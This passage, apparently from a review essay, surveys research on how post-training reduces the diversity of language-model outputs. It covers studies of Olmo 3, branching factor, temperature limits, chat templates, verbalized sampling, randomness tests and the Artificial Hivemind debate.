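The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Most of Think's loss came from the two-teacher examples. Instruct started its SFT from that narrowed model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity, probably because its examples came from more sources. DPO then removed much of that gain. Think and Instruct finished with almost the same diversity.

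In Olmo 3, the same method removed a lot of diversity or very little, depending on how much the earlier stages had left. This helps explain why earlier studies attributed the loss of diversity to different methods. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Later work attributed the loss to DPO in story writing and to SFT in reasoning. The Olmo 3 comparison covers only one model family at one size, and its two main lines differ in several ways besides the number of teachers.

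Sampling settings explain little of the loss of diversity. The recommended settings for the base model are a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, but the study used 0.6 and 0.95 for every model. Using the study's settings instead of the recommended ones lowered the base model's diversity by 11%, compared with the 62% fall from the base model to Think after SFT.

During post-training, the wording of the answers often became more varied while their meaning became more similar. On story prompts, a score for the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Because the wording differs so much, someone comparing two of Think's stories could easily conclude that the choices behind them were independent.

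Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models answer directly by supplying an empty block of reasoning, and report that this did not restore diversity and made little difference on most tasks. Their detailed results include an exception for summarization of Reddit posts, where semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries were also worse, and an automatic judge preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Averaged over all 15 tasks, diversity was about 0.14 without reasoning, 0.12 with it, and 0.32 for the base model, so most of the narrowing is in the weights.

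RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, yet it kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Sinha and colleagues show that such training eventually leads to collapse, but a real run can stop long before that. This run didn't change the model much in other respects either. On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

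### Fewer choices at each token

Semantic diversity compares finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, look at the individual draws and measure the *branching factor*, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. The calculation starts from entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the possible next tokens. They average the entropy over the length of the text and take the exponential:

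branching factor = exp(total entropy of the text / number of tokens)

A model that always sampled evenly from eight tokens would have a branching factor of 8, and one with only one possible token at each step would have a branching factor of 1.

"How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon" compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories, using 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1. Post-training reduced the branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token, by a factor of two to five overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. A model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5% has a branching factor of 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 equally likely openings, and 1.2 to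 about two and a half.

Losing variety in the opening can change the decision. In the refund example, half the copies opened with the refund policy and usually refused. If post-training raised that share to 98%, the overall probability of approval would fall from 0.55 to about 0.21. Copies would still differ, but they would have lost one of their two sources of variation. The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. A model that reasons at length therefore has few choices left by the time it reaches its final answer.

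Part of this narrowing seems to depend on how a reply begins. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", the models' branching factor dropped quickly too. The researchers suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that pretraining had already created. This hypothesis fits with research on *chat templates*, the fixed markers that software places around each message so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. Yun and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that these templates reduce diversity. Copies of a chat model normally receive the same markers, so they all start from the same cue.

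### Defaults that carry over to new topics

In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when the training signal favours one side of a question that has no right answer. They used 2,953 two-choice questions about everyday decisions, built around six cultural contrasts such as individual versus group goals. One question was whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model to Llama 3.1.

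All three methods produced what the researchers call *default collapse*, in which models increasingly give the trained side's answer to neutral questions. With SFT, the models favoured the trained side on nearly all of the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference spread to questions about work and family, which the training data left out, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. A narrow set of training examples can therefore make copies of a model answer alike in situations the training didn't cover.

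After enough training, the models also chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to answer from the other one. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. In Llama 3.1, a short round of training on that identification task alone raised the model's ability both to identify the matching answer and to answer from the requested view from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. This suggests that the other view was still easy to recover from the weights, although ordinary sampling would almost never have produced it.

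The researchers deliberately made the data one-sided, so these results show how collapse can happen, but not how far it has gone in commercial assistants. The multiple-choice score also depends only on which answer is more probable. A model that gives the trained side 55% on every question scores the same as one that gives it 99%, but 10,000 copies of the first model would split almost evenly.

### When narrowing is the purpose

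Developers want narrowing when a question has one right answer. Sixteen attempts at a GSM8K problem include at least one correct answer about 95% of the time for both the base model and Think. The base model could already reach the right answer, and post-training made it do so reliably. As a result, voting helps less after post-training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but adds only 0.4 points to Think's 93%.

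To separate the useful loss of wrong answers from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. If post-training had removed only mistakes, correct answers would be as varied as before. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), 57–64% on the mathematics tasks, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Correct solutions to the same mathematics problem agree on the result, so the narrowing among them is in how they are set out.

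A base model's variety is also a doubtful baseline, because some of it comes from accumulated error. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of text that base models write with how well the same models predict human text. In a well-calibrated model the two would match. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, entropy per token kept rising as the generated text grew longer, while human text stayed about equally predictable. When a model happens to write an odd token, it must continue from it, and the continuation tends to be odder still. Larger models did little better on ordinary prose.

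Instruction tuning lowers this entropy, which helps explain why assistants can write long, coherent text. It also makes the models worse at predicting the full range of what people write. Cao and colleagues found that entropy had fallen too far in the largest tuned models. A base model can therefore overestimate how varied human answers would be, while an assistant can underestimate it.

The loss of diversity is harder to defend where many answers would be acceptable. An automatic judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but 16 stories from either model had only as much variety as about 2.6 entirely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. On the conversations about contested values, both models kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. In a separate test for contradiction, however, Think's answers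 to the same prompt still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's had begun to agree. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or simple inconsistency. Either way, two models with the same measured diversity can differ in whether their copies take the same position.

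## What temperature, decoding and prompts can change

An operator whose copies agree too often can turn up the temperature, which requires no retraining. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. At T = 2, this means taking the square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, but odds of 999 to 1 only fall to about 32 to 1.

| Split at T = 1 | Split at T = 1.5 | Split at T = 2 | Copies out of 10,000 taking the rarer option at T = 2 | Temperature needed for a 75/25 split |
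|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 81 / 19 | 75 / 25 | 2,500 | 2.0 |
| 98 / 2 | 93 / 7 | 87.5 / 12.5 | 1,250 | 3.5 |
| 99.9 / 0.1 | 99 / 1 | 97 / 3 | about 310 | 6.3 |

Raising the temperature is therefore least effective where copies already behave almost identically. Under the weakest KL penalty, reward training left the nearly equal answer with a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and sampling at T = 2 would raise that only to about 2 in 10²².

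### Reweighting without adding options

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove what temperature can and cannot reach. Let q(y) be the probability of a whole answer y. Applying temperature to whole answers gives

q_T(y) ∝ q(y)^(1/T)

This operation keeps the answers in the same order, so the most likely answer is the same at every temperature. An answer with probability zero stays at zero. The effective number of answers rises with T. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most likely answer or answers, so the effective number approaches the number of answers in first place, which is usually one. As T grows without limit, every answer with nonzero probability becomes equally likely, and the effective number approaches the count of those answers. Temperatures in between produce every value between these two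 limits.

A temperature can produce the right amount of variety and still distribute probability incorrectly among the answers. In one example, a model gives six answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, for an effective number of about 3. The target probabilities are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, for an effective number of 4. Raising the temperature to about 1.5 brings the model's effective number to 4, but the last answer then has a probability of about 0.045 instead of 0.30. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. A temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data, but more of the probability fell on text unlike anything in that data.

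A language model gives every token some probability, so no option is truly missing. Skobelev and colleagues therefore add a practical version of the result. If a group of options has a total probability of ε, the chance that at least one of M samples lands in it is at most Mε. For 10,000 copies sampling once each and a total probability of one in a million, that chance is at most 1%.

Applying temperature to whole answers keeps them in the same order of probability, but it can change which decision is most likely, because many answers can express the same decision. Suppose a model refuses a refund with one sentence that has probability 0.4, and approves it with six different sentences that have probability 0.1 each. Approval leads by 60 to 40 at T = 1. At T = 2 it leads by 75 to 25, so raising the temperature makes copies of the model agree on the decision more often. At T = 0.5 refusal leads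 by 73 to 27. In practice, software applies temperature to each token separately, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that this does not preserve even the order of whole texts.

When the answer is a single choice from a list, the order does hold. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 on opinion questions at temperatures from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature flattened the answer probabilities and improved the average score from 0.39 at T = 0 to 0.53 at T = 2, but no temperature did better than a distribution rebalanced by another method.

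### Why the text breaks before the decision changes

Using T = 6, as the table at the start of this section might suggest, is impractical because high temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose one sensible next word has a probability of 0.9995, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens have 10⁻⁸ each, or 0.05% in total. At T = 1.4 the unsuitable tokens together reach about 9%, which is roughly nine wrong tokens in a 100-token reply. At T = 2 they reach 83%, so most of the text is gibberish, while a 99.9/0.1 decision has only moved to 97/3.

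Temperature can't separate a rare but reasonable option from a rare mistake. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that valid next tokens did not reliably rank above invalid ones, and that the long tail of unlikely tokens contained both. Cut-offs such as top-p remove much of this tail, but they can also remove the rare reasonable option. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler discards an option at 3% when its rival has 97%, so every copy makes the same choice even at T = 2.

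Slocum and colleagues show this damage in two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, a preference-trained model kept giving the doctor the same name. At T = 1.4, the names and relationships varied more, but many stories contained non-words, and one printed example turns into fragments of computer code.

A higher temperature can also make runs more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran long conversations with no set topic among three copies of a model, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. Going from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary by about 36 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and 21 in GPT-4-mini. The difference in meaning between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02 in Phi-4, and from 0.27 to 0.04 in GPT-4-mini. The text at temperature 2 was often incoherent, so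 part of this fall may come from how the distance measure treats gibberish. Within a conversation, meaning usually shifted most at intermediate temperatures, but the effect of these temperatures on differences between runs depended on the model.

### Chat templates weaken the effect

The chat template around each prompt also limits how much variety temperature can add. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models nine tasks, including explaining everyday facts, finishing stories, writing news, and recommending books and places to travel. They presented each task both with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B's answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Even plain labels for the user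 and the assistant reduced variety.

Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template. Entropy was also lower with the template, especially early in a reply. This fits the arithmetic above, since temperature has little effect when one option is already much more likely than the others.

Asking for variety in the prompt did not fully offset the template's effect. On eight of the nine tasks, a small Llama model told to be creative produced less varied output than the same model with a bare instruction. On book recommendations, the request lowered the entropy of the recommended titles from 2.15 to 0.95.

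When Yun and colleagues removed the template from a model they had trained with it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%, and a reward model rated the model's general answers lower. Their measures mostly concern meaning and topics. The recommendations are the closest to decisions, because a reader might act on them.

### Whether small differences grow over a long run

An agent may make hundreds of choices in a row, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that this loop can turn a small difference in output into a different course of action. Given the same customer message, an agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another, and recommend escalation in a third. If such differences kept growing, copies of the agent could diverge even if the distribution of their initial outputs was narrow.

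Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the fixes. They combined three open models with two sets of agent software and ran each combination on every problem ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a recommended temperature. Runs on the same problem diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then used different strategies. This happened even at temperature zero, where the remaining differences come from numerical noise and the environment the agent works in.

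Runs on the same problem differed much less in their results than in the steps they took. With one set of agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. All five attempts succeeded on 15.5% of problems and all five failed on 47.1%, so the runs reached the same result on about 63%. If the model had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, all five would succeed on about 0.5% and fail on about 12%, for a total of about 13%. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems per attempt, and its five runs reached the same result on about 73%.

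*ReFold* (2026), a study of how agents manage long histories, ran seven agent configurations twice each on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero. In six of the seven pairs of runs, the number of solved tasks differed by only one to three, although two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved and two to seven went from unsolved to solved. The two runs in each of those six pairs had the same result on 78% to 90% of tasks.

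In both studies, runs that took different paths often had the same outcome, because the difficulty of the task mattered more than the path. But passing the tests is a coarse measure, since two successful runs can produce quite different code. That variety would be valuable if the danger were a security flaw repeated in every copy.

Kong and colleagues' experiments with conversations between agents suggest that early differences can last without growing much. Runs at temperature zero still differed, partly because the agents had different names in each run, and later turns preserved or amplified these differences. In conversations of 1,000 rounds at T = 0.9, runs often stayed within one region of meaning for long periods, and different runs sometimes settled in different regions. These regions were close together, with their centres 0.16 apart on average, and the text from the last 500 rounds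 was only about 0.19 away from the first ten rounds. The agents had no outside task or new information, so runs of a coding agent that receives test results may spread out more.

### When ordinary sampling was enough

Some of the best evidence for sampling comes from competition mathematics. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered AIMO 3, a contest of 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times at temperature 1 with the same prompt, and a weighted vote picked the answer. Over 21 runs, the system solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

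Nitarach then tried to make the attempts less alike by giving some of them other strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The system scored 40 with three of the eight attempts on other strategies, 40 with five, and 38 with an even mix of two attempts on each of four strategies. At a low temperature of T = 0.5, where extra variety should have helped most, the even mix scored 36 and the single prompt scored 38. Other temperatures made little difference to the single prompt, which scored 40 at T = 0.8, and 37 at T = 1.2 with a min-p cut-off (a rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one).

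Nitarach concludes that sampling at a high temperature already decorrelates the errors, leaving little for different strategies to add. The scores are consistent with this, but most come from a single run, and several are within the baseline's normal variation. They make a large benefit from mixing strategies unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The strategies were also weaker on their own, so mixing them changed the accuracy of the attempts as well as their variety.

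The paper's direct measurement of correlation does not support its conclusion. For a problem with v correct attempts out of N, Nitarach calculates

ρ = [v(v−1)/(N(N−1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

The numerator simplifies to −v(N−v)/[N²(N−1)] and the denominator to v(N−v)/N². Their ratio is therefore always −1/(N−1), regardless of the attempts' outcomes. With eight attempts it is −0.143, so the negative values in the paper are not evidence of decorrelation.

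The contest's organizers provided better evidence by sampling the same model more often. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. With 100 attempts, that rose to about 49. The best run with voting solved 42. Ordinary sampling therefore reached correct answers that a vote would miss, so the attempts differed in a useful way. Sampling is better suited to long mathematical arguments than to yes-or-no decisions with a strong default, because a long argument can diverge at many points and has many possible wrong answers.

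### Widening the distribution itself

Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling* as a remedy for mode collapse. The user prompts the model to write several answers in one reply, with a probability for each, and software can then draw one answer from the list. Suppose a model approves a refund 99.9% of the time when asked directly, but lists approval at 70% and refusal at 30%. Drawing from the list with those probabilities would split the copies 70/30. Getting the same split from the direct question would take a temperature of about 8. If each copy took the first answer on its list, the copies would probably still agree.

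Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared verbalized sampling with a training method of their own. PRISM trains a model on several different good answers to each prompt, and adds random noise to the model's internal representation of special tokens in the input. During training, the model learns to use the noise to choose between answers. The noise then works like a private random number in each copy's prompt, except that the model has been trained to respond to it. The researchers generated 30 stories for each of 100 prompts:

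| Method | Variety, Qwen2.5-7B | Quality, Qwen2.5-7B | Variety, Llama-3.1-8B | Quality, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |
| PRISM with the noise switched off | 37.7 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 46.6 |

Variety here is the average distance in meaning between stories, multiplied by 100. AI judges scored quality out of 100. Both methods increased the range of ideas, not just of wording. Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on mathematics. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 79.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 76.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, at least one attempt was correct on seven of the 30 problems, compared with three after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests measure how many solutions the attempts reach, not how copies would divide over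 a decision.

An operator can also make copies reason in different languages. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had four open models think in one of 15 languages and then answer in English. The models answered each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times at temperature 0.6, and a classifier counted the answers that differed in substance. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers per question when thinking in English, compared with an average of 5.4 for the other languages and 6.2 for Hebrew. Average quality fell from 96.8 to 95.8 out of 100. Using a different language for each sample increased variety further, especially with more samples, and covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values. The main measure again concerns ideas, because the questions had no single correct answer and did not lead to any action.

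Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead. The usual KL penalty combines a reward for variety with a penalty for text that the reference model finds unlikely. They give these parts separate weights, α and β, which leads to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary result. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both the same probability. With both weights at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the preferred answer become 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would reduce them only to about 1,000 to one. With α = 1, the trained model would match the raters' 80/20 split.

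The method worked best at intermediate values of α, and quality fell at very high ones. It varied the doctors' names, genders and family relationships in the stories while damaging the text much less than ordinary temperature did. But rewarding variety directly can go wrong. When Kong and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning, separate runs became more different only because each repeated different nonsense.

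Skobelev and colleagues come closest to measuring decisions. They gave four small models a demographic profile and a multiple-choice question from one of three large opinion surveys. They compared how often two answers from the same model would match to how often two real people from that group agreed. For three of the models, answers matched between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the people's did. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could widen the gap. On the American General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human rate, rose to more than twice that rate when fine-tuned on few examples, and recovered only with more.

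This training makes a model's answers as varied as those of the people it imitates. If 95% of a group would choose the same option, about 9,500 of 10,000 well-calibrated copies will choose it too, so a system that needs an even split has to produce it another way.

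## How much repeated samples of one model differ

Researchers have repeatedly sampled the same model on several kinds of request. The most obvious way to get an even split is to tell each copy to choose at random. No answer is then better than another, so any leaning towards one comes from the model. Most real requests are less open. A request for a metaphor has many good answers, but some are far more familiar than others, and a medical decision may have good reasons on both sides. Some studies compared the wording and ideas in the copies' texts. Others compared the copies' choices, which is the only one of the two comparisons that directly tests whether copies act in unison.

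### Coin flips, integers and PINs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models from seven companies 200 choices between equivalent options, with an instruction to choose at random. Each model made each choice 50 times at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off. For a simulated coin toss, these were the shares of the 50 answers that fell on the model's more common side:

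| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

A fair coin tossed 50 times would average about 56% on this measure and exceed 64% about one time in 30. Here, 21 of the 28 results exceed 64%. The language of the prompt can reverse the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost entirely "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly "Heads" in French. A population of copies serving users in several languages would therefore look more evenly split than the copies serving any one language.

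Giving models more options did not reliably make their answers more varied. When asked to pick a random integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the same integer every time in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5 varied its answers in English but always gave the same integer in Chinese. Most models favoured ±3 and ±7. The most varied results in English had a normalised entropy a little over 0.80, where 1 means that all 21 integers are chosen equally often. An even choice among about 11 of the integers would give the same score.

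Four-digit PINs look like an exception, since most models seem to have rarely repeated one in 50 attempts. This may be because sampling can vary several digits in a PIN but only one word in a coin toss. Zheng and colleagues report near-perfect uniformity for most models, with scores between 0.87 and 0.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating one PIN. But 50 samples can't show that a model chooses evenly among 10,000 PINs. Even if all 50 were different, the published formula would give log 50 / log 10,000, or about 0.42. The higher scores must use another scaling, probably one that treats 50 different PINs as perfect. On that scale, a model that chose evenly among only 1,000 PINs would produce about one matching pair in 50 samples and still score 0.99.

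A tiny cue in the input can also lead nearly every copy that receives it to make the same choice. One item showed four roses in a row, identical except for a 1% blur along the edges of the third, too slight for a person to notice casually. Asked to pick a rose at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred one 44 times out of 50 with English instructions and 50 times out of 50 with Chinese ones. A bias towards the third position may explain some of this. Other models also favoured the blurred rose, but less strongly, and two favoured the second rose when the instructions were in English.

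In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) tested six older or smaller models with 75,600 requests for a random number, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2. These models' answers were also often nearly fixed, and the most common number depended on the model and the language. One model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning could differ greatly between replies, using imaginary dice, invented phone numbers or the letters of random words, and sometimes considered as many as 40 numbers in a single reply, but the model still usually chose one of the same few.

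Llama-3.1-70B can judge whether random samples fit a probability better than it can generate them. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave the model sets of 100 software-generated zeros and ones and asked whether a stated probability could have produced them. It reliably rejected wrong probabilities, but the sets it generated itself often failed the same test. Across 101 target probabilities, with 100 answers for each, the share of ones missed its target by an average of 25 percentage points. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points through chance alone. The best of four phrasings cut the average miss to about 12 points, but a different phrasing worked best for other models, and asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

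Xiao and colleagues' remedy brings randomness in from outside. Their method adapts *rejection sampling*, a standard statistical technique, to a conversation with a model:

1. Software tosses a fair coin and gives the model the result, 0 or 1, as a candidate.
2. The model compares the candidate with the target probability and accepts or rejects it.
3. After a rejection, the software supplies a new candidate.

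If the target is a 30% chance of a 1, the model should accept every 0 and three in seven of the 1s. Of 100 candidates, it would then keep 50 zeros and about 21 ones, so about 30% of the values it keeps would be ones. For a fair coin, the model should accept everything, so all the randomness comes from the software. Averaged over the four phrasings, the method reduced Llama's error from about 20 points to 6. For a population of copies, the method has the same advantage as the charger's random delay, because the spread of their answers no longer depends entirely on the trained weights.

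### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied real user requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor or a short blurb. They took 100 requests from a collection of 26,000, sampled more than 70 models 50 times on each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They turned the answers into vectors and compared them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. This measure reflects wording, style and ideas together, but not actions.

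For 79% of model-query combinations, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p sampling with settings intended to increase variety, but 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were more alike than one might expect. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, and two models occasionally produced identical answers. For each query, the researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if each model had its own way of answering.

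In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time. They wrote that the answers formed just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They concluded from the min-p result that developers would have to change how they train models to restore variety.

### How alike should answers to one prompt be?

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar two clearly different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any answers that stay on topic would score above that baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language, a rough length and much of their vocabulary, even if their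 ideas differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from data that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. It consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer's team found these pairs in two ways, by clustering the answers' vectors for 50 prompts and by having a language model label the core idea of each answer for 15 prompts.

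| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | almost none |
| Same prompt, different ideas (model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same model and prompt, min-p sampling | not given | 61% |

Answers with different ideas therefore pass the 0.8 mark quite often, and the 0.7 mark more often than not. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question, but not all of it does, since 61% is 1.9 times the higher baseline and 3.1 times the lower one. The baseline text was also all written by models, so if models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the effect.

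The count of about eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same weakness. The count would be one if the models' answers were completely separated, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if they were completely mixed, with nothing in an answer to show which model wrote it. Eight is nearer to complete separation, but nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

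The reanalysis finds that the metaphors concentrate on one comparison, the river, rather than forming two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and labelled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of comparisons, calculated from entropy, was 1.86. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets of answers also have a long tail of rare comparisons, including glaciers, candles, pickpockets and calligraphers.

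Time was also an unusually favourable example, because answers from the same model varied less on it than on any of the other eleven topics Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen before collecting data. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might also lean towards it.

They next tested whether changing the prompt, rather than the sampling rule, would increase variety. Asking for an original metaphor, or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, raised the measured variety on most topics. Among answers that the labeller could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which is within chance variation, and the labeller could not classify up to 45% of the answers to the new prompts, compared with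 20% before. Most of the gain in variety may therefore be in how the answers are worded.

The following month, Jiang and colleagues published a revised version. In it, they say that pairs of answers to different prompts are not a matched baseline, describe the river and the weaver as two regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot of the data, and call decoding an important part of the solution. They kept the similarity figures and still report a pronounced hivemind effect in the abstract.

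### Comparing models with people

Neither team had human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service but gave up when they suspected that language models had written most of them. For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) instead used an existing collection of volunteers' answers to chat prompts in many languages. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and sampled each of 23 open models 50 times per prompt.

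| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The ordering supports the hivemind claim, but it rests on comparing one resampled model with a group of people. Nobody asked one person the same question 50 times with a fresh memory each time, and a single person might repeat themselves as much as a model does. Davey and colleagues chose to compare a model with a group because people who used to hear from many others may now all consult the same model. The same comparison is right for copies that replace separate human decision-makers. For the narrower question of whether models resemble each other more than people do, the fair figures are 0.750 and 0.657, and the gap between them is less than half the gap between one resampled model and a group of people.

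The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could have distorted the result. Davey and colleagues repeated the same-model comparison with two other ways of computing the vectors, and with a simple count of shared four-character strings. Each time, one model's answers were more alike than different people's in all 13 languages, and cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap. They compared different models using only one set of vectors. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 languages, but less alike in Basque. Some of the smallest models looked varied in languages such as Japanese and Basque only because they produced incoherent text.

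The central finding therefore holds despite the criticism. Repeated answers from one model are more alike than answers from different people, and the newer models Schaeffer and colleagues tested averaged 0.805, about the same as the older ones. The claim that answers fall into two clusters does not hold, nor does the inference that only retraining can help, and the effect is smaller than the original baseline made it appear. In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues emphasize similarity between models more than repetition within one. Davey and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching models adds more variety than resampling does.

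A similarity of 0.857 does not show how 10,000 copies would split on a decision, because two essays can share most of their sentences and recommend opposite choices.

### Votes predicted from a voter's profile

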